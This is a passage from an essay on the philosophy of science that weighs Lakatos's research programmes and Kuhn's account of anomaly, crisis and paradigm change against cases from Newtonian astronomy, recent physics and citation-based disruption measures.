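The evidence about Newton is better. Before the *Principia* he wrote a short tract, *De Motu*, and then expanded it. The expanded version includes a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Newton's Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica* call the "Copernican scholium". The passage remained unpublished until 1893. In it, Newton says that because the sun moves about the centre of gravity, the planets do not move exactly in ellipses and never follow the same orbit twice. He had evidently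 worked out from theory that his simple models were false, as Lakatos supposed.

The order of the steps is less certain. The same passage mentions the action of the planets on one another, which comes near the end of Lakatos's sequence. Lakatos also puts the wobbles of spinning balls before the bulging planets, which is physically problematic because the sun and moon can tilt the earth's axis only by pulling on its bulge. He says the mathematics of balls delayed the *Principia* by more than ten years, but Newton drafted *De Motu* in 1684 and the *Principia* came out in 1687, which leaves little room for such a delay in the middle of the sequence.

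Historians also disagree about how much observation guided Newton. Cohen (1981) described a "Newtonian style" in which Newton built a mathematical system in his mind that shared some features with the physical world, then adapted it by repeatedly comparing it with nature. *Heuristics of Newtonian Gravity* (Sfetcu, 2019) gives a similar account, summarising work by Cohen and George Smith, another historian of Newton's physics. In this account, Newton went from one body to two and then to three or more, using the systematic differences between each ideal case and the real motions as evidence for the next case. If this is right, he needed the anomalies that Lakatos says he could ignore.

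Ducheyne (2005), in *Mathematical Models in Newton's Principia*, rejects Cohen's account, partly because it describes Newton as testing hypotheses by their consequences, a method Newton rejected. Ducheyne writes that nature "did not enter the scene" in one change of model, which is close to Lakatos's view.

Both sides may be right about different steps. Newton could tell from the third law that the sun must move, without looking at the sky. But theory alone could not have told him that Neptune existed. Astronomers later found it because Uranus strayed from its calculated path. The positive heuristic probably explains the early models better than the later ones. Once astronomers had added the factors they knew the early models left out, they had to learn from the discrepancies that remained. According to Smith, in *Closing the Loop*, by 1887 no scientific theory had been tested more extensively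 or stringently than Newton's theory of gravity, but within three decades Einstein's was replacing it.

### Does the standard work only in hindsight?

Paul Feyerabend, a philosopher and friend of Lakatos, argued that nobody can use the distinction between progressive and degenerating programmes as a guide unless it comes with a time limit. A programme that seems to be degenerating may soon begin a long period of success. Lakatos set no limit, so Feyerabend called his standards "verbal ornaments". Kuhn also demanded criteria that scientists could use at the time, and said that without them Lakatos had "told us nothing at all".

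Lakatos answered that his critics had confused judging a programme with telling people what to do. A scientist may reasonably stay with a degenerating programme as long as she does not deceive herself about the risk of failure and admits that the programme's public record is poor.

Lakatos weakened this answer by going on to say that journal editors should refuse most papers from such programmes and that foundations should refuse them money. This is advice, given to editors and funders instead of scientists, and they need to know when to act on it. A foundation that gave up on Prout's idea in 1860, when Stas did, would have stopped funding a programme that Lakatos thought there was never a good reason to abandon. A funder can still use his standard to judge which of two programmes has the better record so far, but not to decide how long to wait for the worse one to recover.

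Kuhn also replied that he and Lakatos largely agreed. In Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, which first published Lakatos's long essay, Kuhn wrote that the hard core, work in the protective belt and the degenerating phase closely matched his own concepts of paradigm, normal science and crisis. Lakatos partly agreed and described normal science as a research programme that has achieved a monopoly, but he thought such monopolies were rare and short, and that science does better when programmes compete.

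Kuhn and Lakatos also differ over a scientist's daily work. Kuhn's scientist looks for a likeness to a solved problem, while Lakatos's takes the next problem on a list. A scientist can do both. She can take the problem of extended bodies from the list and then solve it by copying an exemplar, which is how Huygens dealt with the extended bob of a pendulum. But working from a list also involves planning further ahead, which Kuhn's examples of learning by likeness do not require.

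### A plan with its end in outline

Newton's study of a solar system with one planet was outcome-directed planning, because he chose the problem expecting its solution to help him with the real solar system. Work planned this way could take a very long time to finish. Sfetcu dates the completion of the argument for universal gravity to a century after the first edition of the *Principia*, which was sixty years after Newton's death.

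The outcome, however, was a better theory, and Newton could pursue it without predicting much about the rest of the world. He had to judge which problems he could solve and which simplifications he could remove later. His plan resembles the chess program's in this respect, since the program searches far ahead but only through positions on a board.

Newton's successors needed even less foresight to carry the programme on, because they could see what each model left out. A mathematician who joined at the third model could notice that it ignored the attraction between planets and try to add it, without having the whole sequence of models in mind. A programme can therefore run for much longer than any of its members plans ahead. Starting one is harder, because someone has to find a first model that is simple enough to solve and close enough to the truth to be worth correcting. Lakatos says that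 Newton despised people like Robert Hooke, who hit on a first model but could not develop it.

These plans also did not specify where they would end. Newton could say he wanted a theory that accounted for the motions of all the planets, and Bohr could say he wanted one for all the atoms, but neither could have written the theory down in advance. In the jug puzzle, by contrast, the solver knows the exact amount of water she wants. A programme's followers can still test each step, by checking a proof or comparing a predicted wavelength with the measured one, and they can change later steps when a result surprises them, as Sommerfeld did.

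Even a theorist's plan sometimes depends on other people. In September 1694, while working on the motion of the moon, Newton visited John Flamsteed, the first Astronomer Royal. Some of Flamsteed's observations contradicted Newton's theory, so Newton told him to reinterpret them and explained how. Flamsteed did so and wrote back five weeks later with the result. Lakatos suspects that repeated corrections of this kind, from a man who made no observations himself, led to their bitter quarrel.

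## How does puzzle-solving lead to crisis?

Newton knew that his first models were false and roughly how to correct them. Other failures surprised his followers, and nobody had a correction ready. Kuhn thought that such surprises can eventually overturn a paradigm. He also thought that normal science is very good at producing them, although the scientists doing it are not looking for anything new.

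### Precise expectations

A scientist has to know fairly precisely what should happen in order to notice that something has gone wrong. In 1895 Wilhelm Röntgen was passing a current through an evacuated glass tube to study cathode rays when he saw a chemically coated screen glowing some distance away. He had shielded the tube, so the screen should have stayed dark. At least one other physicist had seen such a glow but had not discovered its cause. Röntgen investigated for seven weeks before announcing the discovery of X-rays. The eminent physicist Lord Kelvin at first thought they were a hoax.

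Expectations can also hide a discovery. In the 1770s chemists tested the "goodness" of air by mixing two volumes of it with one volume of nitric oxide over water and measuring the gas that remained. Ordinary air left about one volume, and the chemists expected any other gas to leave more. When Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier tested oxygen this way, it also left about one volume, so both men took it for a kind of air. Much later Priestley happened to try four times as much nitric oxide, and almost nothing remained.

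Kuhn concluded that the more precise a paradigm becomes, the better its followers can detect its failures. They build special equipment to measure what they expect, and with it they find small departures from those expectations that nobody could have seen before.

### From anomaly to crisis

Most of these departures eventually go away. Newton's theory gave the wrong speed for sound, for example, and the explanation came from experiments on heat that physicists had done for another purpose. Kuhn wrote that a scientist who stops to examine every anomaly "will seldom get significant work done".

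Kuhn doubted that any general rule picks out the anomalies that deserve more attention. Some matter because they conflict with a basic principle of the paradigm. Others get in the way of something people need, as errors in astronomy did when the Church wanted to reform the calendar. A long-known anomaly can also become urgent because of progress elsewhere. According to the phlogiston theory, a burning body gives off a substance called phlogiston, so it should get lighter. Chemists had known for centuries that some metals get heavier when roasted, but this didn't trouble most of them, because wood gets lighter and few chemists thought that weight measured the amount of matter. In the eighteenth century they began to use balances routinely and to trap the gases from their reactions, and they found many more cases of weight gain. Meanwhile, Newton's theory of gravity persuaded them that extra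 weight meant extra matter.

Chemists could still adjust the theory by supposing that phlogiston had negative weight, or that something else entered the metal as the phlogiston left. By the early 1770s there were almost as many versions of the theory as chemists working on gases. Kuhn regarded this as a typical symptom of crisis, because people who each patch the paradigm differently no longer agree on what it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that an anomaly is especially troublesome if it casts doubt on equipment that much of the field relies on.

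A crisis can be miserable for those involved. Shortly before Werner Heisenberg's first paper on the new quantum mechanics in 1925, Wolfgang Pauli wrote to a friend that physics was too difficult for him and that he wished he had been a film comedian. But Kuhn argued that even in a crisis, scientists give up a paradigm only when they have another to replace it, because without one they could not do research. Some crises therefore end when someone solves the problem by ordinary means, others end when the field leaves it for a later generation with better tools, and the rest end in a new paradigm.

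### The playing cards

Kuhn found a model for this process in a psychology experiment. In *On the Perception of Incongruity*, Bruner and Postman (1949) showed 28 students five playing cards each. Some cards had the wrong colour for their suit, such as a red six of spades. Each card appeared three times for 10 milliseconds, then three times for 30, and so on up to a full second, until the student named it correctly twice in a row.

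Students needed 28 milliseconds on average to recognise a normal card and 114 to recognise a trick card. They had recognised every normal card by 350 milliseconds, but still failed to recognise about 10% of the trick cards at one second. All but one at some point saw a trick card as a normal one, calling a red six of spades the six of hearts, for instance. Half saw a compromise, such as a purple or brownish card. Sixteen became confused at exposures that should have been long enough, and one of them said he was no longer sure what a spade looked like. Some sensed that something was wrong before they could tell what it was.

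Practice with trick cards seemed to help. Students needed 360 milliseconds for a trick card when it was the first card they saw, 230 when they had already seen one trick card, and 84 when they had seen two or three. Earlier normal cards made no significant difference. However, Bruner and Postman admitted that their design did not separate this effect from that of the card's place in the sequence. The figures are also hard to reconcile with the overall average of 114 milliseconds. At most half of a student's trick cards could have come after two others, so an ordinary average of these groups would be well above 114.

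The experiment is weak support for a theory of science. *On the Perception of Incongruity*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat it, by Horner and Tung in 2011. The entry describes the outcome as mixed and quotes their conclusion that the findings did not fit "an interpretation of resistance to incongruities". In *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Influences on Observation*, Brewer and Loschky (2005) doubt that experiments on the early stages of perception bear on scientific practice. They argue that most scientific data do not depend on what a scientist perceives, and that where they do, only the finished perception matters. Kuhn left open whether the experiment was more than a metaphor.

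The card experiment also differs from laboratory research because the psychologists had painted the trick cards themselves, so a student who felt that something was wrong was right. In a laboratory, a surprising result is often a mistake. Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues (2004), in *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind*, followed three leading molecular biology laboratories and analysed twelve of their weekly meetings. Of the 417 results that came up, 223 were not what the scientists had predicted. The scientists first blamed the method, such as a wrong incubation temperature, for 196 of these and offered a theoretical explanation for only 27. They followed up 154 of the unexpected results, and the surprise appeared again in 84. They gave theoretical explanations for 51 of those 84.

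The study of biologists is better evidence for the first part of Kuhn's account than the card experiment is. The biologists resisted surprising results at first, with good reason, because they knew how often experiments go wrong. They changed their minds when the surprises persisted. But they were revising hypotheses about how particular genes and viruses work. None of the 51 explanations needed a new framework for biology, so the study does not show how a field loses confidence in its paradigm.

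### Three failures of Newton's theory

Newton's theory of gravity had three famous failures, each with a different kind of cause. The first concerned the moon's apogee, the point of its orbit farthest from the earth. The apogee moves slowly round the earth because the sun disturbs the moon's orbit. Astronomers saw it advance by about 3 degrees a month, but Newton's calculation gave only 1.5.

In the 1740s the mathematicians Alexis Clairaut, Leonhard Euler and Jean d'Alembert each did the calculation again and got about half the observed motion. In 1747 Clairaut proposed adding a small term to the law of gravity that would matter only at short distances. Then he carried the calculation further. In later notation, the monthly advance is

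360° × (¾*m*² + (225/32)*m*³ + (4071/128)*m*⁴ + …)

where *m* is the length of the month divided by the length of the year, about 0.075. The first term gives 1.5 degrees. Because *m* is small, it seems safe to ignore the others, but the second has a much larger coefficient and adds 1.1 degrees. The third adds another 0.4. In 1749 Clairaut withdrew his new law and announced that Newton's was enough.

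When able people repeatedly fail to solve a puzzle, their failures are evidence against the paradigm only to the extent that they are independent. Clairaut, Euler and d'Alembert worked separately, but all three had stopped at much the same approximation, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked.

The second failure was in predicting the position of Uranus, which by the mid-1840s was about a thirtieth of a degree from its calculated place. George Airy, the Astronomer Royal, suspected that the law of gravity might not hold exactly so far from the sun. Urbain Le Verrier in Paris assumed instead that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus, and calculated where it should be. Johann Galle looked for the planet from Berlin on 23 September 1846 and found Neptune that night, within a degree of the predicted place.

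Le Verrier then found a discrepancy in the orbit of Mercury. Its perihelion, the point closest to the sun, shifts by about 574 seconds of arc (0.16 degrees) a century. The pull of the other planets accounts for about 531 of these, leaving 43, though Le Verrier's own estimate in 1859 was 38. He proposed the same kind of solution as before, an unseen planet or a ring of small bodies between Mercury and the sun. A country doctor reported that he had already seen such a planet crossing the sun, and Le Verrier believed him. Astronomers named it Vulcan, and several others reported seeing it over the next two decades, but it does not exist. Brewer and Loschky use the two predicted planets to show that a true theory helps observers and a false one misleads them.

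Others tried changing the law. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall pointed out that Mercury's orbit would come out right if gravity fell off with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. But the same change would turn the moon's orbit by an extra 140 seconds of arc a century, and within ten years astronomers knew the moon's motion well enough to rule that out. In 1915 Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity gave an extra advance, in radians per orbit, of

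6π*GM*/(*c*²*a*(1 − *e*²))

where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* the sun's mass, *c* the speed of light, *a* the average of the planet's greatest and least distances from the sun, and *e* a measure of how elongated its orbit is. For Mercury this is about a tenth of a second of arc per orbit. Mercury goes round 415 times in a century, so the total is 43 seconds.

| | Moon's apogee | Uranus | Mercury's perihelion |
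|---|---|---|---|
| Discrepancy | 1.5 degrees a month | 2 minutes of arc by the mid-1840s | 43 seconds of arc a century |
| Someone proposed changing the law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cause | An approximation in the mathematics | An unknown planet | Newton's law was not exact |
| Year of the solution | 1749 | 1846 | 1915 |

Astronomers could not tell from the size of a discrepancy whether it would require a new theory of gravity. The moon's was more than 150,000 times as large as Mercury's, yet only Mercury's required one. Nor could they tell from how long a discrepancy went unexplained, since the motion of the moon's apogee took about sixty years to explain and that of Mercury's perihelion took fifty-six. Past success also misled them. In 1859 they had good reason to expect another planet near Mercury, because Le Verrier, who proposed it, had predicted Neptune by the same method thirteen years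 earlier.

### Two recent anomalies

Physicists recently had a case that looks like the moon's. A muon is a particle like an electron but about 207 times as heavy, and it acts as a tiny magnet. Its magnetism is slightly stronger than the simplest quantum theory predicts, because particles that appear briefly around it add to the effect. The standard model, the accepted theory of particles and forces, predicts the size of this excess. In 2020 the accepted prediction was 116,591,810 hundred-billionths, with an uncertainty of 43. In 2021 the combined result of an experiment at Fermilab and an earlier one was 116,592,061, with an uncertainty of 41. The gap was 4.2 standard deviations, which chance would produce about once in 37,000 tries if the prediction and the error estimates were right. Many physicists hoped an undiscovered particle was responsible.

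In 2025, Fermilab's final measurement brought the experimental average to about 116,592,072, with an uncertainty of 15, so the anomaly had persisted as the data got much better. But earlier that year an international group of theorists had raised the prediction to 116,592,033, with an uncertainty of 62, which made the gap smaller than the combined uncertainty.

The theorists had previously calculated the contribution of particles made of quarks from measurements of collisions between electrons and their antiparticles. A new experiment in Novosibirsk disagreed with the older ones, so the theorists switched to large computer simulations. Nobody has had to change the standard model so far. But the collision experiments still conflicted when the theorists published, and if the older ones turn out to be right, some of the anomaly may come back.

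The other case concerns dark energy, the name for whatever is making the universe expand faster, an effect that two surveys of exploding stars revealed in 1998. In the standard picture, dark energy has the same density at all times, and the ratio of its pressure to its density, *w*, is always −1. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona, tests this by mapping galaxies at different distances. Its scientists let *w* vary according to the formula

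*w* = *w*₀ + *w*ₐ(1 − *a*)

where *a* is the size of the universe relative to its size today. A constant density requires *w*₀ = −1 and *w*ₐ = 0. In March 2025, with data on more than 14 million galaxies and quasars, they reported that a changing *w* fitted better. The preference was 3.1 standard deviations when they combined the map with the radiation left over from the early universe. Adding exploding stars gave between 2.8 and 4.2, depending on which catalogue they used.

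The catalogue that gave 4.2 sigma put *w*₀ at about −0.75 and *w*ₐ at about −0.86. With these values, *w* was below −1 until the universe reached about 71% of its present size, which is impossible in the simplest theories of changing dark energy. In November 2025 the catalogue's team published a new calibration of its exploding stars, and the preference for changing dark energy fell from 4.2 to 3.2 sigma. Particle physicists usually require 5 sigma before they claim a discovery.

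Each explanation of the Newtonian failures has a counterpart here. The calibration may still be slightly wrong, the universe may contain something cosmologists have left out, or the accepted theory may need to change. More data will probably narrow the choice, but the astronomers collecting it cannot yet tell whether they are refining the accepted theory or helping to replace it.

### Can anyone certify a puzzle in advance?

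A puzzle, in Kuhn's sense, has an assured solution within the paradigm. These cases suggest that the assurance is always provisional, because scientists find out whether a problem has such a solution by trying to solve it. Kuhn held that almost every problem normal science treats as a puzzle can also be seen as evidence against the paradigm. For example, Hendrik Lorentz tried to explain within the physics of Newton and Maxwell why nobody could detect the earth's motion through the ether, the medium thought to carry light. Einstein saw the failure to detect this motion as a reason to rethink that physics.

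Experts can also disagree about how serious an open problem is. Einstein found the inconsistencies in the early quantum theory intolerable, while Bohr expected normal research to remove them. Kuhn thought such disagreement is useful because it spreads the risk. Research would stop if every scientist treated every anomaly as a crisis, but paradigms would hardly ever change if no one treated any anomaly that way.

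Nobody can therefore guarantee that every problem on a research list will stay within the paradigm. A funder, or a developer who wanted an AI system to do only normal science, could still choose problems that seem likely to. Kuhn thought that normal methods resolve most anomalies, so these choices would usually be right. But Mercury's perihelion would have looked like one of the safest choices, and explaining its motion required general relativity.

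The developer could instead restrict the solutions that a scientist may propose. Suppose Le Verrier had worked under a rule against changing the law of gravity. He would still have correctly predicted Neptune and wrongly predicted Vulcan, since he looked for planets anyway. His work on Mercury would still have been useful, because he and his successors measured the discrepancy in its orbit precisely enough for Einstein to know that 43 arcseconds per century was the right answer. People who never leave a paradigm can therefore still produce evidence that helps others replace it.

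### Paradigm changes without a crisis

Critics object that many paradigm changes did not follow a crisis, and some of the best examples are Kuhn's own. Lavoisier recorded his doubts about phlogiston in a sealed note in 1772, less than a year after the first thorough study of the weight problem and before Priestley's publications had shown how serious the theory's problems were. Thomas Young proposed that light was a wave when the accepted theory of light was in only slight trouble. Historians also dispute whether a crisis led to Planck's radiation law of 1900. Genetics was not in crisis when James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA in 1953, though it is debatable whether their work replaced a paradigm or gave biologists one where they had none.

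General relativity is an awkward case too. Mercury's orbit had been a known anomaly for half a century, but in Kuhn's view it played no part in creating the crisis that preceded Einstein's theory. Einstein needed a new theory of gravity mainly because Newton's, in which gravity acts instantly at any distance, conflicted with special relativity, which Einstein had published in 1905. He hoped early on that the new theory would explain Mercury's orbit, and he used the orbit as a test. The anomaly did much more to confirm the new paradigm than to discredit the old one.

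In his 1969 postscript, Kuhn weakened his claim, calling crisis only "the usual prelude" to a paradigm change and saying that nothing important in his argument required one every time. He added that a field may also enter a crisis by adopting an instrument or a law developed in another field. Allowing for paradigm changes without a crisis makes his account more plausible but harder to test, because such changes no longer contradict it and he did not count how often each kind occurs.

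*Kuhn's Misconceptions of (Normal) Science* (2017) goes further, arguing that Kuhn exaggerated scientists' commitment to their paradigms, that most important discoveries come from normal science, and that the revolutions he described are not central to scientific progress. If that is right, science could get a long way without crises. But if paradigms can change without a crisis, funders and developers cannot rely on one to warn them that research is about to stop being normal.

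## Is there a sharp line between normal science and paradigm change?

A paradigm change would be easy to recognise even without a crisis if it differed sharply enough from normal science. Kuhn's original account suggested that it did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought scientific revolutions differ from normal science in kind, not just in their rate of progress. Normal science adds to a stock of solutions, but in a revolution scientists may also lose some explanations. For example, chemists who believed in phlogiston could explain why metals are more alike than their ores by saying that all metals contained it. Lavoisier's followers gave up this explanation and had no comparable one to replace it.

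Many critics doubted that real research divides so neatly.

### The London colloquium

In 1965 philosophers met at Bedford College, London, to discuss Kuhn's work. Paul Feyerabend was supposed to debate Kuhn but fell ill, so John Watkins took his place, and Popper chaired. The papers appeared in 1970 in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, along with Kuhn's replies.

Popper accepted that normal science exists, but in *Normal Science and Its Dangers* he called it a danger to science and even to civilisation. Lakatos summed up Popper's own ideal as "revolution in permanence", with criticism central to science. Popper also thought there must be many gradations between Kuhn's normal scientist and his revolutionary. His example was the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, who largely followed James Clerk Maxwell and started no great revolution, but fought the scientific fashion of his day.

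Kuhn replied that a permanent revolution makes no more sense than a square circle, because scientists have to live with a framework and explore it before they can break out of it. He wanted scientists to save criticism of the framework for special occasions. His argument is a good reason to expect long periods of uncritical work, but it doesn't help to classify Boltzmann's work as normal science or paradigm change.

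Watkins argued in *Against 'Normal Science'* that Kuhn had made paradigm change impossible. If everyone in a field shares one paradigm until an incompatible one replaces it, the new one has to arrive more or less complete, but theories take years to build. Lavoisier, for example, published his textbook of the new chemistry in 1789, seventeen years after his sealed note on phlogiston. Kuhn had written that a new paradigm sometimes emerges all at once, in the middle of the night, but also that it might be only a hint for others to develop, and that scientists change their allegiance gradually, not as a single group. These qualifications answer much of Watkins's objection. They also mean that some members of a field can do normal science for years while others develop the paradigm that will replace theirs.

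In *Consolations for the Specialist*, Feyerabend objected that puzzle-solving is not unique to science. A gang of safe-breakers also has accepted methods and works on problems it expects to solve, and a member who cannot open a safe blames himself. Kuhn answered that a field needs more than agreement on fundamentals and a turn to puzzles to become a science. It must also make testable predictions and regularly succeed with some of them. It needs a theory that justifies its techniques and suggests how to improve them, and the improvements must be hard enough to demand great talent. Most gangs would fail at least the theory requirement.

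Feyerabend's other objection was that rival theories coexist. Nineteenth-century physicists had Newton's mechanics, a theory of heat that did not involve atoms, and Maxwell's theory of electricity and magnetism. The three were incompatible, and special relativity came out of the conflict between Newton's mechanics and Maxwell's theory. Feyerabend concluded that scientists defend old theories and invent new ones at the same time, instead of alternating between the two.

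Kuhn could reply that separate communities may work within separate paradigms. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, he describes an investigator who asked a physicist and a chemist whether a single atom of helium is a molecule. The chemist said it was, because it behaves like one in the theory of gases. The physicist said it was not, because it does not give out the kind of light that molecules do. Each answered as his field had trained him to, and neither field was in crisis. But if paradigms belong to such small groups, conflicts between them could start a revolution at any time.

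### Revolutions among twenty-five people

Stephen Toulmin, a British philosopher, went furthest in rejecting a sharp line. In *Does the Distinction between Normal and Revolutionary Science Hold Water?* he compared Kuhn to the geologists who had explained breaks in the fossil record by great catastrophes. Later geologists found smaller and more numerous breaks, until the supposed catastrophes merged into ordinary change. Toulmin expected the same to happen to scientific revolutions. If every revision of a concept is a small revolution, science changes much as species do, through many small variations, some of which survive.

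Kuhn said that his idea of a revolution had always included small ones. He had counted the discoveries of X-rays and Uranus among them. Astronomers had recorded Uranus as a star at least seventeen times before 1781, when William Herschel noticed that it moved and took it for a comet. Some months later, other astronomers worked out that it was probably a planet. Kuhn suggested that this experience prepared astronomers to find the asteroids.

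Kuhn added that to decide whether an episode was normal or revolutionary, one first has to ask "for whom?" Oxygen changed the foundations of chemistry, but to most mathematical astronomers it was just another gas.

Kuhn developed this answer in his 1969 postscript, where he described a revolution as a reconstruction of a group's commitments. It need not be large, or look revolutionary to anyone outside a community of perhaps "fewer than twenty-five people". He thought changes on this scale happen regularly.

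A hypothetical example shows how Kuhn and Toulmin could both be right. Suppose that a discipline contains 100 small communities, and that each reconstructs its commitments once every 30 years. A member of one community would see decades of normal science, while someone watching the whole discipline would see a revolution about every four months.

Kuhn's retreat kept the difference in kind between normal science and revolutions but made it much less useful. In the first edition, revolutions seemed to be rare events that historians could easily recognise, such as the work of Copernicus or Einstein. After the postscript, an observer needs to know which community is involved and what its members were committed to before and after the change to recognise one. Kuhn had trouble writing down even the rules that a group shared, so it must often be hard to tell whether twenty-five people have reconstructed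 their commitments or only filled in details.

Kuhn later looked for a more exact test in the way that scientists classify things. Under one of his rules, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the "no-overlap" principle, two categories in a classification can share members only if one category contains the other. Before Copernicus, astronomers counted the sun and the moon as planets but not the earth. Copernicus's followers counted the earth but not the sun or the moon. Mars belongs to both categories, but the sun belongs only to the old one and the earth only to the new one, so a single classification can't include both categories. By this test, Copernicus's followers did more than add to the old astronomy, regardless of how many people were involved. But scientists in a narrow speciality can reclassify their material too, so revolutions are still not rare by this test.

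### Darwin's theory and the cloud chamber

Kuhn took most of his examples from physics, astronomy and chemistry. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr looked for Kuhn's pattern in biology and mostly didn't find it. In *The Advance of Science and Scientific Revolutions* (1994), he argued that active branches of biology have no periods of normal science, because minor revolutions always occur between the major ones. Even major revolutions can be slow. Within about fifteen years of *On the Origin of Species* (1859), most biologists accepted that species share common ancestors. But they did not generally accept natural selection, Darwin's explanation of how species change, until the 1930s or later, and until then it coexisted with rival explanations.

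Mayr argues more convincingly against quick paradigm changes than against differences between paradigms. Believing that God created each species separately is very different from believing in common descent, however long the change between these frameworks takes. But if biologists were changing parts of their framework throughout those decades, no single date separates their normal work from their revolutionary work.

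In *Image and Logic* (1997), the historian of physics Peter Galison argued that theory, experiment and instruments each have their own history, and that breaks in one do not usually coincide with breaks in the others. He compared them to rows of bricks laid so that the joints in one row do not line up with the joints in the next. In 1911, Charles Wilson photographed the tracks of particles in a cloud chamber, a vessel of damp air in which particles leave trails of droplets. Physicists replaced the theory of the atom in the mid-1920s, but Carl Anderson used the same kind of instrument to discover the positron, the electron's antiparticle, in 1932. In Galison's view, this continuity helps hold physics together when a theory changes.

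If the parts of a paradigm change at different times, a theorist can be doing revolutionary science while a colleague who builds cloud chambers is doing normal science.

### Scoring papers by their citations

Case studies like these depend on which cases a historian chooses. In 2017 Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith proposed a measure that anyone can apply to millions of papers or patents, the consolidation-disruption or CD index. They reasoned that if a paper makes earlier work obsolete, later authors will cite it without citing the work it was based on. If it only extends the earlier work, they will cite both. For a given paper,

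CD = (*i* − *j*)/(*i* + *j* + *k*)

where *i* is the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, *j* is the number that cite it and at least one of its references, and *k* is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself. The score runs from −1, when every later paper cites both, to 1, when every later paper cites only the new one. Researchers usually count citations for five years.

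Suppose six later papers cite only the new paper, two cite both it and its references, and two cite only its references. The score is (6 − 2)/10 = 0.4. The table shows how the score could change even if the new paper's influence stayed the same.

| Situation | *i* | *j* | *k* | CD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original case | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Thirty more authors cite one of its references | 6 | 2 | 32 | 0.1 |
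| The database has lost its list of references | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (*Nature*, 2023), Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk calculated the index for 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They found that average scores had fallen since 1945, a decline that Curry and Waltman (2026) summarise in *Disruption eruption* as around 90%. If the index tracks Kuhn's distinction, the average paper has become much more like normal science.

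### The missing references

In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), Holst, Algaba and colleagues traced most of the fall to the problem in the table's last row. Park, Leahey and Funk had included 972,161 papers with a score of exactly 1 in their averages, but a fault in plotting software hid these papers from the 2023 paper's charts. Holst and colleagues could not see the papers' reference lists because the main database, Web of Science, is not public. In SciSciNet, a free alternative, they found that 97% of papers with a score of 1 had no recorded references. They checked 100 of these by hand, and 93 did have references in the original document. Such errors were more common in older records, so the average score would have fallen as the records improved. The decline almost disappeared when the papers scoring 1 were removed.

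The hidden papers, which score 1, made up only 4.3% of the total, but they strongly affect the average because most scores are close to zero. *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2025) reports an average score of 0.040. If that average covers the same papers, the hidden ones contribute about 0.043 to it, and the rest average slightly less than zero.

Park and colleagues replied that the decline still appears under their critics' own tests. When they corrected their Web of Science analysis for papers without references, the predicted score still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010. That is nearly the difference between the score of an average paper and the average for Nobel prizewinners' papers, which is 0.131. They also found that about a fifth of the SciSciNet records they could match were editorials, obituaries, book reviews and other items that weren't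 research, and that the sample included 456 *For Dummies* guides. Web of Science contained 48 of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues had checked, and it recorded the references properly for 45 of them.

*Nature* published the critique and a reply on 12 August 2026. The critique's title now claimed, more cautiously, that faults in the data "can partially drive" the decline. Vincent Ginis, who led the research, told his university, VUB (2026), that the correction did not show science was becoming more groundbreaking either. According to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*, his team said they had reconstructed the Web of Science analysis and their criticism held, while Funk said they had done so improperly. Curry and Waltman point out that outsiders could have joined in if the data had been open. On 22 October, Curry's *Meta Morsels 3* (2026) still described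 the dispute as not fully resolved.

Park and colleagues have the stronger argument about Web of Science, at least on the evidence they report. With 22 million papers, almost any difference is statistically significant, but a fall of 0.082 is also large compared with the usual spread of scores. The original figure of around 90% is much harder to defend because it depends heavily on the papers scoring 1.

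Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli argue in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2025) that scores also fall partly because scientists publish more papers and so cite more earlier work, as in the second row of the table. They reanalysed the data and reported that disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015. INSEAD, where Park works, replies that more than 100 studies have found a decline, some without using citations. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory of such studies, includes a study of 463,000 physics papers that found a decline from about 1960, using a measure designed to resist changes in the number of references. But Park, Leahey and Funk helped to compile the inventory, and many of the studies use versions of the same index, so they are not 100 independent pieces of evidence.

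### Two groups or a continuum?

The scores would support a sharp line between two kinds of science only if they formed two groups with few papers in between. A falling average score would not show this, just as the average height of a population can fall without the population dividing into tall and short people.

Disruption scores form a large cluster near zero and a spike at exactly 1, which looks like a sharp line, but the formula creates much of the spike. Any paper without recorded references scores 1 as soon as somebody cites it. Some of these papers did break new ground. Park and colleagues mention Dennis Gabor's announcement of holography and Leo Kanner's first description of autism. But a cited editorial without recorded references gets the same score.

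The remaining scores look like a continuum. Park and colleagues calculate that adding 0.082 to a paper's score would move it from the middle of the ranking to the 93rd percentile. About 43% of papers therefore lie within a band that covers 4% of the scale, and a small error in a paper's score could move it past millions of others. *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress* (2025) also treats disruption as a spectrum.

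This is only weak evidence against Kuhn, because the index may not measure what he was describing. The 2023 paper gives two Nobel-winning works as examples. Watson and Crick's paper on DNA scores 0.62, while a 1965 paper by Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham, which gave physicists a practical way to calculate how electrons behave in atoms and solids, scores −0.22. Historians dispute whether the structure of DNA replaced any paradigm, so a high score does not establish that a paper changed one. A paradigm change also takes many papers, which may still cite the old theory in order to dispute it. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, reject the measure altogether. Even Funk says that citations are "kind of far from the thing that we really want to measure", which is ideas.

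### What a difference of degree leaves

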